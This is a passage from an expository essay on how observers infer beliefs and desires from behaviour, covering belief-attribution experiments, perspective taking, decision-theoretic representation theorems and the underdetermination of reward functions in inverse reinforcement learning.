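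If Angie knows nothing about the fertilisers, she is equally likely to choose any of them, but participants thought she was more likely to choose the best one than the middle one. The difference was 0.43 *standard deviations*, a measure of how much the ratings varied, compared with 2.06 when she knew the figures. Participants didn't reliably distinguish between the middle and worst fertilisers when she was ignorant. An experiment with shampoos gave similar results when the buyer wrongly believed all three brands were equally good. Participants thought her choice needed less explanation if she happened to pick the best.

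Johnson and Rips conclude that people sometimes skip the agent's beliefs and predict behaviour directly from the world, by assuming that agents do whatever best achieves their goals. They compare this with the way infants reason about efficient movement. Another possible explanation is the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. Johnson and Rips reply that if participants had thought Angie knew the figures, they would also have expected her to prefer the middle fertiliser to the worst.

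That reply counts against a complete mix-up but not a partial one. When Angie knew the figures, the gap between the middle and worst fertilisers was 1.20 standard deviations. If participants credited the ignorant Angie with about a fifth of their own knowledge, that gap should shrink to roughly 0.25. The observed gap was 0.14, which is hard to distinguish from 0.25 with only 47 participants in that group.

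Some of the evidence that people skip beliefs when they interpret each other can also be explained without assuming that they do. When the worst option was to apply no fertiliser, participants thought Angie was less likely to choose it, even if she was ignorant. But someone who wants red flowers and is considering fertiliser will probably use some, whether or not she knows which is best.

The tendency to predict that Angie will choose the best fertiliser is a mistake, whatever its cause. An observer who cared only about accuracy would give each fertiliser a one in three chance of being chosen. The mistake may matter less outside the laboratory, because real shoppers usually have some information about quality, such as reviews or a friend's advice.

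People don't always expect too much of others. In Nagel's explanation of the guessing game, a player who reasons two steps ahead expects everyone else to reason only one. Baker and colleagues suggest that assuming people are rational may work better for some activities than others. People have been walking towards food for a very long time and probably do it efficiently, so an observer who assumes efficiency will often be right. The same assumption could mislead her about gambles or investments, where people often don't maximize expected utility.

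### Which beliefs people mention

An observer who is right about everything someone believes still has to choose which beliefs to mention. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) imagine Sally turning her fruit basket upside down to look for her keys. Sally believes she owns a fruit basket, but if someone asks what she is thinking, we would say she thinks her keys might be in it.

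They showed 41 people animations of a player searching boxes for the keys that would unlock the way to a treasure chest. After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to give that description. The team compared the rankings with three properties of the statements:

- *Accuracy* was the probability that the statement was true, given what the player had done.
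- *Informativity* was how much the statement would tell a listener who could see the scene but had drawn no conclusions from the player's moves.
- *Causal relevance* depended on whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and whether having it would have led her to act as she did.

Causal relevance correlated with people's rankings at 0.81, compared with 0.43 for informativity and 0.36 for accuracy. Accuracy and informativity together correlated at 0.68, and adding both to causal relevance raised its correlation only to 0.82.

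The result doesn't show that people care little about whether their model of the player predicts what she does, because "accuracy" here is a property of a single statement. Descriptive accuracy depends on how well a whole ascribed model predicts actions, and a statement can be accurate without helping with that. If the player has just opened box 2 and found it empty, then "she believes that box 2 is empty" is almost certainly true, but it may not help anyone predict which box she will open next.

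Causal relevance is the closest of the three to descriptive accuracy. It includes the probability that the player would do what she did if she had the belief, which is much like the likelihood used to score the ten mornings with the umbrella. The participants preferred beliefs that affected behaviour, but they were choosing between statements about one player. The team's model assumed throughout that she was roughly rational, so the experiment didn't test whether people would give up that assumption to predict her better.

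The choice of statements also made accuracy look less important than it probably is. Ying and colleagues deliberately used only plausible statements, because they expected people to prefer true statements to false ones. Accuracy could therefore explain little of how people ranked them. They acknowledge that in many of their scenarios the causal measure and the combination of accuracy and informativity favoured similar statements.

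In one scenario, the player walked to box 3, and one statement was that she thought the red key was in box 2 or box 3. The causal measure gave this a low score because a rational player would have tried box 2, the closer box, first. Participants ranked the statement differently, perhaps because they thought someone was more likely to walk to the further box than the model predicted, or because they understood "or" in another way.

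### Imagining and asking

People can try to improve their model of another person by imagining themselves in that person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people whether this would help on tests of understanding others, and about two thirds said it would. They then ran 25 experiments in which they told some participants to take the other person's perspective. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies, and predicting which activities a partner would enjoy.

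Across all 25 experiments, instructing people to take another person's perspective made them slightly less accurate, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The participants who received no instruction were also trying to work out what someone else thought or felt, so the experiments tested the effect of making an extra effort to imagine that person's perspective. They didn't show that people would do just as well if they ignored it altogether.

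The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted their partner's answers, on a seven-point scale, to 20 questions about the partner's opinions. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all the questions, only the even-numbered ones, or only the odd-numbered ones. They discussed the opinions in words, so they still had to guess which number their partner would choose. The table gives separate results for the even and odd groups.

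| What the predictor did | Average error (points on the scale) | Answers exactly right | Answers they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the questions | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the questions | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about three answers exactly right. The couples had been together for ten years on average, but those who relied on what they already knew did only a little better than chance. Asking helped a lot, but only with the questions the couples had discussed. This is unsurprising because the researchers had picked unrelated opinions.

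People also had little idea how accurate they were. Those who had asked about everything were far more accurate than those who had imagined their partner's day, but not much more confident. If people can't easily tell which of their models predicts well, it is hard for them to choose the most predictive one even when they want to. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on mind-reading, concludes that asking is the most widely effective method and that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective one.

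Imagining another point of view tends to make people less *egocentric*, or less likely to assume that others think as they do. Eyal and colleagues point out that this can reduce accuracy when two people are alike. In an earlier study of married couples, people would have predicted their partners' preferences better if they had given their own. Comparing others with ourselves, which is how Stich thinks we understand them, may therefore work well for predicting a spouse but poorly for predicting a stranger.

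The experiment measured predictions of partners' stated opinions. Someone who says she would like to spend a year in Paris might turn down the chance, so predicting her answers is only part of predicting what she does.

### Living up to an ascription

The discussion so far has assumed that a mind stays the same while an observer studies it. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki object that this leaves out much of what we do when we ascribe thoughts and desires to people. When we tell people what they think and want, or they tell us, we also create expectations that they try to live up to. Zawidzki uses the term *mindshaping* for the various ways people make one another's minds more alike and easier to predict.

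Suppose the colleague says she thinks it will rain and then leaves her umbrella at home. Her friends could conclude that she was less confident of rain than they had thought, but they are more likely to ask her what she was thinking. She might feel silly and take the umbrella next time. Her statement about her own belief was partly a commitment, and her friends held her to it. By contrast, a weather forecaster who wrongly predicted rain would have to change the forecast.

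The experiment with couples may show a related effect. The two partners' own opinions correlated at 0.44 when the predictor had asked about all the questions, compared with 0.31 when the predictor had received no special instruction. Eyal and colleagues suggest that the predictors may have adjusted their attitudes to fit what they had just heard. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it concerns the people interpreting rather than those being interpreted. Still, anyone who comes to agree with her partner will find the partner easier to predict.

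Mindshaping could explain part of why ordinary interpretation works. Zawidzki argues that many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any act, and that people can reliably pick out the right one only because imitation, teaching and shared norms have already made them similar. If he is right, assuming that people are rational predicts their behavior well partly because people correct one another when they are unreasonable. But mindshaping can't explain all of the success. Nagel's players had no chance to adjust their guesses to match anyone's forecast, and a chess computer protects its rook whether or not we expect it to.

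Prediction can still be the right aim when an ascription changes behaviour, because an observer can include that effect in her model. Suppose the colleague takes her umbrella on seven in ten grey mornings if nobody comments, and on nine in ten after a friend has called her a careful person. A model that gives a probability of 0.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second predicts her behaviour better than one that ignores the friend's comment. The observer could test for such an effect by telling the colleague her prediction on some mornings and not on others.

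The objection is more serious when more than one ascription would come true. Suppose being called careful makes the colleague take her umbrella nine times in ten, but being called hopelessly forgetful makes her give up and take it only five times in ten. Whichever description her friend chooses, the colleague's later behaviour will seem to confirm it. The friend can use an accurate model to predict the effect of each remark, but still has to decide which one to make.

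## Can behaviour separate what an agent believes from what it wants?

Suppose someone offers the colleague a choice of two free tickets. One pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays a dollar if it stays dry. She doesn't mind which she gets, but adding a cent to either prize would make her choose that ticket. At least two explanations fit her behaviour. The obvious one is that she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and values a dollar equally in both. The other is that her credence in rain is 0.8, but a dollar is worth only a quarter as much to her in the rain because she would spend it at an ice-cream stand that closes in wet weather. The rain ticket is then worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and the dry ticket 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so she would still be indifferent.

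We can call these the *even-odds* and *likely-rain* readings. An observer cannot choose between them by using an urn of 100 numbered balls. He could offer a third ticket, which pays a dollar if someone draws one of the first k balls, and find the k at which she values it the same as the rain ticket. On the even-odds reading, k is 50. On the likely-rain reading, a guaranteed dollar is worth 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the urn ticket is worth 0.4 × k/100. The rain ticket is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so k is again 50.

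On the likely-rain reading, the colleague has *state-dependent* utilities, meaning that the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which she receives it. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* has a general recipe for constructing such rivals. Suppose that credences p and utilities u fit someone's preferences. Take any other credences c that rule out none of the states p allows, and set

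v(x, s) = u(x) · p(s)/c(s)

as the utility of outcome x in state s. Then c(s) · v(x, s) = p(s) · u(x), so every act keeps its old expected utility.

The same recipe can rescue the friend who earlier put the colleague's credence in rain at 0.9 when the observer put it at 0.6. The friend multiplies the observer's utilities by 0.6/0.9 for rain and by 0.4/0.1 for dry weather:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
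|---|---|---|---|
| *Observer's credences* | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| *Friend's credences* | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Take the umbrella | 3.33 | 20 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 40 | 4 |

The friend now has to say that the colleague cares far more about her comfort on dry days than on wet ones. That claim is odd, but it is consistent with her umbrella habits.

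### What a representation theorem proves

Economists and philosophers have often hoped to use *representation theorems* to recover an agent's credences and utilities from her preferences. A representation theorem shows that if her preferences satisfy certain conditions, called *axioms*, there are credences and utilities on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One common axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The best-known theorems are those of Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, and Richard Jeffrey. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that these theorems make different assumptions, but all show that preferences with a rich and coherent enough structure have a numerical representation. *Ramsey's representation theorem* (Bradley 2004) argues that Ramsey's should be understood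 as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief.

Savage's theorem shows, in a limited sense, both that suitable credences exist and that no others would do. Savage separates *states*, such as rain, from *consequences*, such as having a dollar, and treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one credence function fits them, and the utilities are fixed except for their zero point and unit.

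However, Savage assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. A dollar is therefore worth as much in rain as in dry weather, and indifference between the two tickets must mean a credence of 0.5. The colleague's preferences could satisfy all of Savage's axioms even if the likely-rain reading were true. The theorem would then give the wrong credence, because it assumes that utilities are not state-dependent.

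Jeffrey's theory doesn't need this assumption. Its objects of preference are propositions, which can be thought of as pieces of news. The colleague might prefer learning that tomorrow will be dry to learning that it will rain. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over infinitely many propositions, and that any proposition she doesn't rule out divides into more specific ones. But it requires less of her preferences than Savage's theorem does, and it doesn't usually yield a single credence function.

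Let P and U be credences and desirabilities that fit an agent's preferences, with U set to 0 for a proposition that is certain to be true and so isn't news. Then

P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + kU(X)) and U′(X) = U(X) / (1 + kU(X))

fit them too, for any k small enough to keep 1 + kU(X) safely above zero for every proposition X. The new desirabilities put all propositions in the same order as the old ones, and the product of credence and desirability stays the same. Here is an example with k = 1/30:

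| | Credence | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First model* | | | |
| It will rain | 0.6 | −10 | −6 |
| It will stay dry | 0.4 | 15 | 6 |
| *Second model* | | | |
| It will rain | 0.4 | −15 | −6 |
| It will stay dry | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |

On the first model, the colleague expects rain and mildly dislikes it, while on the second she expects dry weather and dislikes rain more. If her beliefs and desires about the other propositions change by the same formula, the two models assign her all the same preferences.

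The formula fails if some proposition has a desirability of −30 or lower, since its new probability would be zero or negative. If there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for her, the formula would fail in this way for every k other than zero, leaving only one credence function. But people may not have unlimited utilities, which also lead to the St Petersburg paradox, in which an agent should pay any price for a gamble that will almost certainly win her very little.

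### Three ways for a theorem to fail

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that no existing representation theorem could let a radical interpreter work out someone's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about her. They attribute this use of the theorems to both Davidson and Lewis. On their account, the interpreter works out the person's preferences from her physical behaviour and then deduces her credences and utilities. Their argument is a trilemma, in which every existing theorem leads to underdetermination, inapplicability or inaccessibility.

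The problem with the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem is underdetermination, because different probability functions can represent the same preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine two such functions for an agent called Karla. One gives two of her sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If Karla holds a sentence true when its probability is above about 0.5, the functions disagree about which of the two she holds true. Davidson's interpreter needs to know which one it is, because he works out what her words mean by looking for meanings that make the sentences she holds true mostly true. He could therefore end up with two different translations of her language.

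Savage's theorem has the problem of *inapplicability*, because it requires an agent to have preferences among all possible functions from states to consequences. These include *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two constant acts are enough, but an agent may lack preferences about even two. Suppose Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone. She would need a preference about an act with the same consequence whether humanity dies or survives for another 200,000 years. Nobody could perform such an act, and Karla may well have no preference about it. If having beliefs required satisfying Savage's axioms, she would then have no beliefs.

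One reply is that a rational person's preferences can have gaps. According to Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be *coherently extendible*, which roughly means that the gaps can be filled coherently. The theorems then apply to more people, but credences are again underdetermined, because if the gaps can be filled in several ways, each may lead to different credences.

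Savage's framework also doesn't let us assign both a credence and a utility to the proposition that tomorrow will be sunny, though Karla can both expect sunshine and hope for it. Elliott argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that people can have credences about what they will do while they are still deciding, and that this is a problem for attempts to define credence by theorems like Savage's.

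*Inaccessibility* arises when a theory avoids the other problems by using facts that the interpreter can't observe. James Joyce adds to Jeffrey's theory a basic relation of being more confident in one proposition than in another. This relation and Karla's preferences together determine a single credence function. But her preferences don't reveal the relation, which is part of what the interpreter was trying to find out.

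Richard Bradley instead adds preferences about conditional sentences. Karla might prefer to learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken, rather than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see how we could let her choose which *conditional* is true. Davidson's interpreter could ask her to choose between two sentences, but he would first have to know which of her words means "if".

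Prospect theory, which predicted the Zurich students' answers well, doesn't solve the problem either. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that it yields the weights people give to outcomes when they choose, not their degrees of belief. A weight of 0.4 could come from a degree of belief of 0.4 taken at face value or from a higher one that the person discounts.

They think a future theorem is unlikely to succeed, though they don't claim to have proved that none could. The axioms would have to be weak enough for ordinary people to satisfy and strong enough to separate their credences from their utilities. This is a good reason to doubt that preferences *alone* determine what someone believes. An interpreter who also uses that person's history or the causes of their behaviour faces a different problem.

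### Beliefs on a scale from one to ten

Even when Savage's theorem picks out one credence function, it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that without this assumption the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability.

Replace each credence p with b = 9p + 1. The colleague's degree of belief is now 6.4 in rain and 4.6 in dry weather. These add up to 11, although the highest possible degree of belief is 10. She also uses a new decision rule. For each outcome, she multiplies its utility by her degree of belief in the state that produces it, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results:

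- Taking the umbrella scores (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45.
- Leaving it scores (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36.

These are nine times the old expected utilities of 5 and 4. Every other act's expected utility is also multiplied by nine, so the two models always predict the same choices.

Does the new model describe a different mind? *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that it doesn't. Credences aren't numbers, but psychological states that we represent with numbers, and we can represent the same states in more than one way. A traveller who measures a road in kilometres doesn't disagree with one who measures it in miles, provided that both adjust their calculations. On the view the paper favours, *structural realism*, some of the rivals to ordinary expected utility theory are only new notations, but others aren't:

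| Degrees of belief | What else changes to preserve the preferences | Same psychology? |
|---|---|---|
| 10p | Nothing | Yes |
| 9p + 1 | The rule subtracts each utility once | Yes |
| 10 to the power p | The rule multiplies where it used to add | Yes |
| p with its values stretched or squeezed, but in the same order | The agent weights chances differently | No |
| Almost any other probabilities | Utilities depend on the state | No |

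In the fourth row, the colleague might have a credence of only 0.55 in rain but treat it as 0.6 when she decides. This is a different state of mind that leads to the same choice. The last row contains the two readings of the tickets. Zynda's example shows that the laws of probability partly reflect how we choose to write credences down. But b ranks propositions in the same order as p, so the example doesn't show that the colleague's confidence in rain could be anything we like. The ticket example is a bigger problem for an observer who wants to know whether she expects rain.

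### Scrambling a mind

Lewis thought there was a worse problem, which affects even interpreters who know far more than Karla's preferences. Elliott quotes him as saying that the principles of fit, which match attitudes to their causes and effects, underdetermine content "very badly". Lewis's argument uses the simplified agent described earlier, who values an act at the average utility of the possible worlds in which she has her evidence and performs that act.

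We can sort the worlds into groups, so that those in the same group are exactly alike in everything the agent ever observes or does. The value of an act depends only on each group's total probability and average utility. We can therefore shuffle the pairs of probability and utility among the worlds in a group, and the new assignment will fit her behaviour as well as the old one did, whatever evidence she receives.

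Suppose the colleague is deciding whether to make a will, and cares only about how her children fare after her death, which she will never observe:

| | Children comfortable | Children poor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sensible interpretation* | | | |
| Makes a will | probability 0.8, utility 10 | probability 0.2, utility 0 | 8 |
| Makes no will | probability 0.5, utility 10 | probability 0.5, utility 0 | 5 |
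| *Scrambled interpretation* | | | |
| Makes a will | probability 0.2, utility 0 | probability 0.8, utility 10 | 8 |
| Makes no will | probability 0.5, utility 0 | probability 0.5, utility 10 | 5 |

On the scrambled interpretation, she wants her children to be poor and thinks leaving them her money is the best way to make them poor. She would make the will under either interpretation. Asking her wouldn't help, because Lewis's interpreter has to treat her reply as more behaviour, which both interpretations fit equally well.

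Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention a similar example from the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams. In his "bubble" interpretations, the agent thinks that events outside her immediate surroundings are very unlikely and doesn't care about them.

Lewis concluded that having a belief or desire depends partly on the *eligibility* of its content. Some things are presumptively unsuitable for people to believe or want, however well they fit the person's behaviour. He set three kinds of limit: on basic desires, on what people find plausible before they have any evidence, and on the contents themselves. The last favours *natural* properties, whose instances really are alike. For example, the emeralds examined so far fit both "green" and "*grue*", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. An interpreter should presume that people expect unexamined emeralds to be green rather than grue.

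Naturalness doesn't help in the case of the will, because being poor is no less natural than being comfortable. The limit on basic desires does help, since it is hard to understand why an otherwise loving parent would want her children to be poor. None of the three limits clearly settles the case of the tickets. We can easily understand a dollar being worth less to someone when it rains, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that two probability functions need not differ in naturalness.

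Predictive success can't justify Lewis's limits in these cases, because the scrambled interpretation makes exactly the same predictions as the sensible one. The limits need another basis, and Lewis thought they were part of folk psychology.

### Is this only a choice of scale?

Perhaps the observer doesn't need to choose between rival interpretations. Davidson compared them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A speaker's behaviour has a stable pattern, and we can describe it in several ways as long as we use one consistently.

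The comparison works for Zynda's example but not for the tickets. A Fahrenheit thermometer and a centigrade one always agree about which of two baths is hotter, but the two models of the colleague's attitude to rain disagree about whether she thinks rain more likely than dry weather. Such disagreement is unavoidable in Jeffrey's theory, because any two different probability functions on its infinite set of propositions rank some of those propositions differently (Steele and Stefánsson 2020, *Notes to Decision Theory*).

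The disagreement can also matter to other people. Suppose the colleague is an excellent amateur forecaster, and a friend sees that she is indifferent between the tickets. The even-odds reading implies that rain is as likely as not, while the likely-rain reading implies that he should probably pack an umbrella. Both readings predict the same choices by the colleague, but only one gives the friend a good estimate of the chance of rain.

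Dennett would accept a tie between the two readings, but Lewis accepted only milder ties, such as those over a compulsive thief's confused desires. He thought that if two perfect interpretations gave the same agent radically different beliefs, we hadn't yet found all the constraints on interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to hope that further constraints will break the tie in decision theory.

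### What more evidence could add

Elliott replies that Lewis was never committed to the project they attack. Lewis admired decision theory, but he didn't claim that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires, and Elliott sees no reason to think that folk psychology implies that they do. He draws nearly the opposite lesson from the theorems, which yield unique credences only under unrealistic conditions. This suggests that preferences often fail to determine credences when those conditions don't hold.

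Elliott also doubts that choices reveal preferences in the simple way the project requires. Suppose Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes, but if he couldn't, he would rather keep going and let the other cyclist move than stop. We might test this second preference by taking away the option of changing lanes. But if Karl discovers that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and so he stops. Removing the option gives him new evidence, so his choice doesn't reveal what he preferred before.

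Lewis's interpreter therefore asks how Karl would behave after receiving various kinds of evidence. This provides more information than a list of preferences, and Elliott is right that it makes Lewis's theory different from the one in the trilemma. But it doesn't separate the readings of the tickets, or settle the dispute between the observer and the friend. On a bright morning, the observer lowers the colleague's credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.1. If the friend agrees about how strongly a bright sky counts against rain, his figure falls from 0.9 to 0.4. He now gives taking the umbrella an expected utility of 13.3 and leaving it 24, while the observer's figures are 5 and 9. The ratio is the same, so both predict she will leave it. Their predictions will keep matching however the evidence changes, provided she updates by Bayes' rule.

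The source of her credences is more helpful. If it has rained on eight of every ten similar days she has seen, a reasonable person with her history would have a credence of about 0.8. This favours the likely-rain reading, but only if we assume that she learned from the weather in a normal way. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter would first need to know how she understood her evidence and what she believed before receiving it. Elliott answers that the interpreter can work out her experiences, beliefs and desires together, by looking for the assignment that best fits the whole network of causes and effects. This avoids the circularity but still relies on Lewis's limits on what someone might reasonably believe to begin with.

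An observer who already speaks the colleague's language can ask her how likely rain is, and if she says 80 per cent, that is good evidence for the likely-rain reading. Paying her for accuracy can distort her answer. Suppose the payment shrinks with the square of the gap between her forecast and what happens. If money is worth a quarter as much to her when it rains, being wrong matters less to her in that case, and she does best by forecasting 50 per cent even though she believes the chance is 80 per cent.

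A better test is to change whatever makes a dollar worth less to her in the rain. Suppose the observer tells her that the ice-cream stand will stay open whatever the weather. If the likely-rain reading is right, a dollar should now be worth the same to her in rain or dry weather, so the rain ticket should be worth four times as much as the dry one. If the even-odds reading is right, she should still be indifferent between the tickets. If she now chooses the rain ticket, someone could still defend the even-odds reading by claiming that the news made a dollar worth four times as much to her in the rain as in dry weather, which would fit her choices but which nobody would have predicted.

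## Can behaviour separate what an agent wants from how badly it pursues it?

The two readings of the free tickets differed in what the colleague believed, but in both she chose whatever had the highest expected utility for her. An observer who doesn't assume this faces a further trade-off, because any action could be a good way for an agent to get one thing she wants or a bad way to get another.

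### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

Alice sets out for lunch along the shortest route to a vegetarian café. Just before reaching it, she turns into a doughnut shop and eats there instead. She may prefer doughnuts, or she may have wanted the café's food and given in to temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a method for weighing such explanations. In its version, another branch of the same doughnut chain is closer to Alice's starting point, so her walk was an inefficient way of getting either meal.

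Temptation can explain the walk if Alice discounts the future *hyperbolically*. This means that she divides the value of a meal d minutes away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient she is. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which k is 1, a café meal is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 6:

| | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 minutes away: 1.00 | |
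| Second doughnut shop | 6 minutes away: 0.86 | already there: 6 |
| Café by the shortest route | 7 minutes away: 1.25 | 1 minute away: 5 |
| Café by a longer route | 8 minutes away: 1.11 | |

Alice prefers the café when she sets out, but by the time she reaches the second doughnut shop, she prefers the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call such an agent *naive*, because she plans as if her preferences won't change. Beth, a *sophisticated* agent with the same tastes, foresees that she would give in, so she takes the longer route, which doesn't pass the shop.

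The method uses inverse planning, as the food-truck model did. Its possible agents differ in their beliefs and utilities, and also in how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisily they follow the logit rule. All combinations start out equally likely within set limits. If Alice knows where everything is, the result is that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, but not too much more. With the numbers above, its value must be between 8 and 12. Below 8 she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 12 she would have walked past the second one.

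Beth's walk has another explanation if her route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the café. The method also allows for this explanation, and gives it more weight the more likely Beth is to have thought the shop was open.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw one of the two walks after seeing earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's without that background. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences did better than those based on temptation, and the method's three leading explanations of each walk matched people's.

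The third experiment showed 50 people a walker who ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, having taken the longer route. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 people (54 per cent) thought so, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Still, if people assumed that a walker wants whatever she chooses most often, nearly all of them should have said doughnuts. A version of the method without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and could explain the visit to the café only as noise.

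As with the food trucks, these results measure only agreement with observers. More importantly, a model could correctly predict what a real person does and still be wrong about what that person values. Evans and colleagues mention, for example, someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

### Inferring a reward function

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general form of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a computer is given a *reward function*, the machine-learning name for a utility function, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, the computer is given a record of behaviour and a description of what each action leads to, and has to find a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in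 *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had already been working on much the same problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as distance, traffic and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

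Researchers usually assume that the agent chooses optimally, or nearly so. Even with this assumption, behaviour doesn't determine the reward function. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. Alice's example shows why the assumption may be wrong, so we also need to ask what an observer could infer without it.

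### Splitting a policy in two

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation. The *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's good judgement and its biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning the pair predicts exactly what the agent does.

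Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that returns the given policy whatever reward function it receives. Alice's walk is therefore compatible with a love of doughnuts, a hatred of doughnuts, or a wish only to stand on one leg, if we choose a suitable account of how badly she pursues what she wants.

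More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, which is what it would do in every situation, including those that never arise. All the compatible pairs make the same correct predictions, so we can't use descriptive accuracy to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

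Many of these pairs are absurd, and an observer might hope to exclude them by preferring simple explanations. The trouble is that some absurd pairs are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which they call *degenerate*:

- An *indifferent planner* returns π whatever the reward function, and the reward is zero for everything.
- A *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to anything else.
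- An *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function gives −1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to anything else.

Suppose Alice has only two actions at the door of the doughnut shop, stopping and walking on. She stops when she is alone and walks on when she is with a friend.

| Pair | Alone: reward for stopping / walking on | With a friend: reward for stopping / walking on | How the planner chooses | Predicted acts |
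|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ignores the rewards | Stops alone, walks on with a friend |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher | Stops alone, walks on with a friend |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lower | Stops alone, walks on with a friend |

On the first interpretation, Alice wants nothing and acts from blind habit. On the second, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. On the third, she wants to avoid what she does and fails every time. We would probably say that she prefers the café but has trouble resisting doughnuts when nobody is watching. All four explanations predict the same two acts.

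### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A degenerate pair can contain a lot of detail about the agent's behaviour, but so must every other compatible pair, because they all produce the same policy.

Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits to write down. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function gives a program for the policy. Adding another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy", gives the degenerate pair. If the two instructions take 100 bits in total, the degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also need only short additions, so no compatible pair is much simpler than any of these three.

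A similar argument applies to opposite desires. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that maps each reward function to the policy p would give for its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the minus signs cancel. If Alice wants the café and pursues it imperfectly, we can predict her behaviour equally well by saying that she wants to avoid the café and has a planner that pursues the opposite of what she wants, with the same imperfections. The second description is only slightly longer, since it adds just two minus signs.

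The difference may not even be that large. Engineers often write programs that minimise a penalty, and these take no more code than programs that maximise a benefit. A program that reproduces Alice's behaviour may contain a number for each meal and a procedure that seeks out high numbers. We can't tell from its length whether to call those numbers her rewards, or to call their negatives her rewards and say that the procedure perversely seeks out low rewards.

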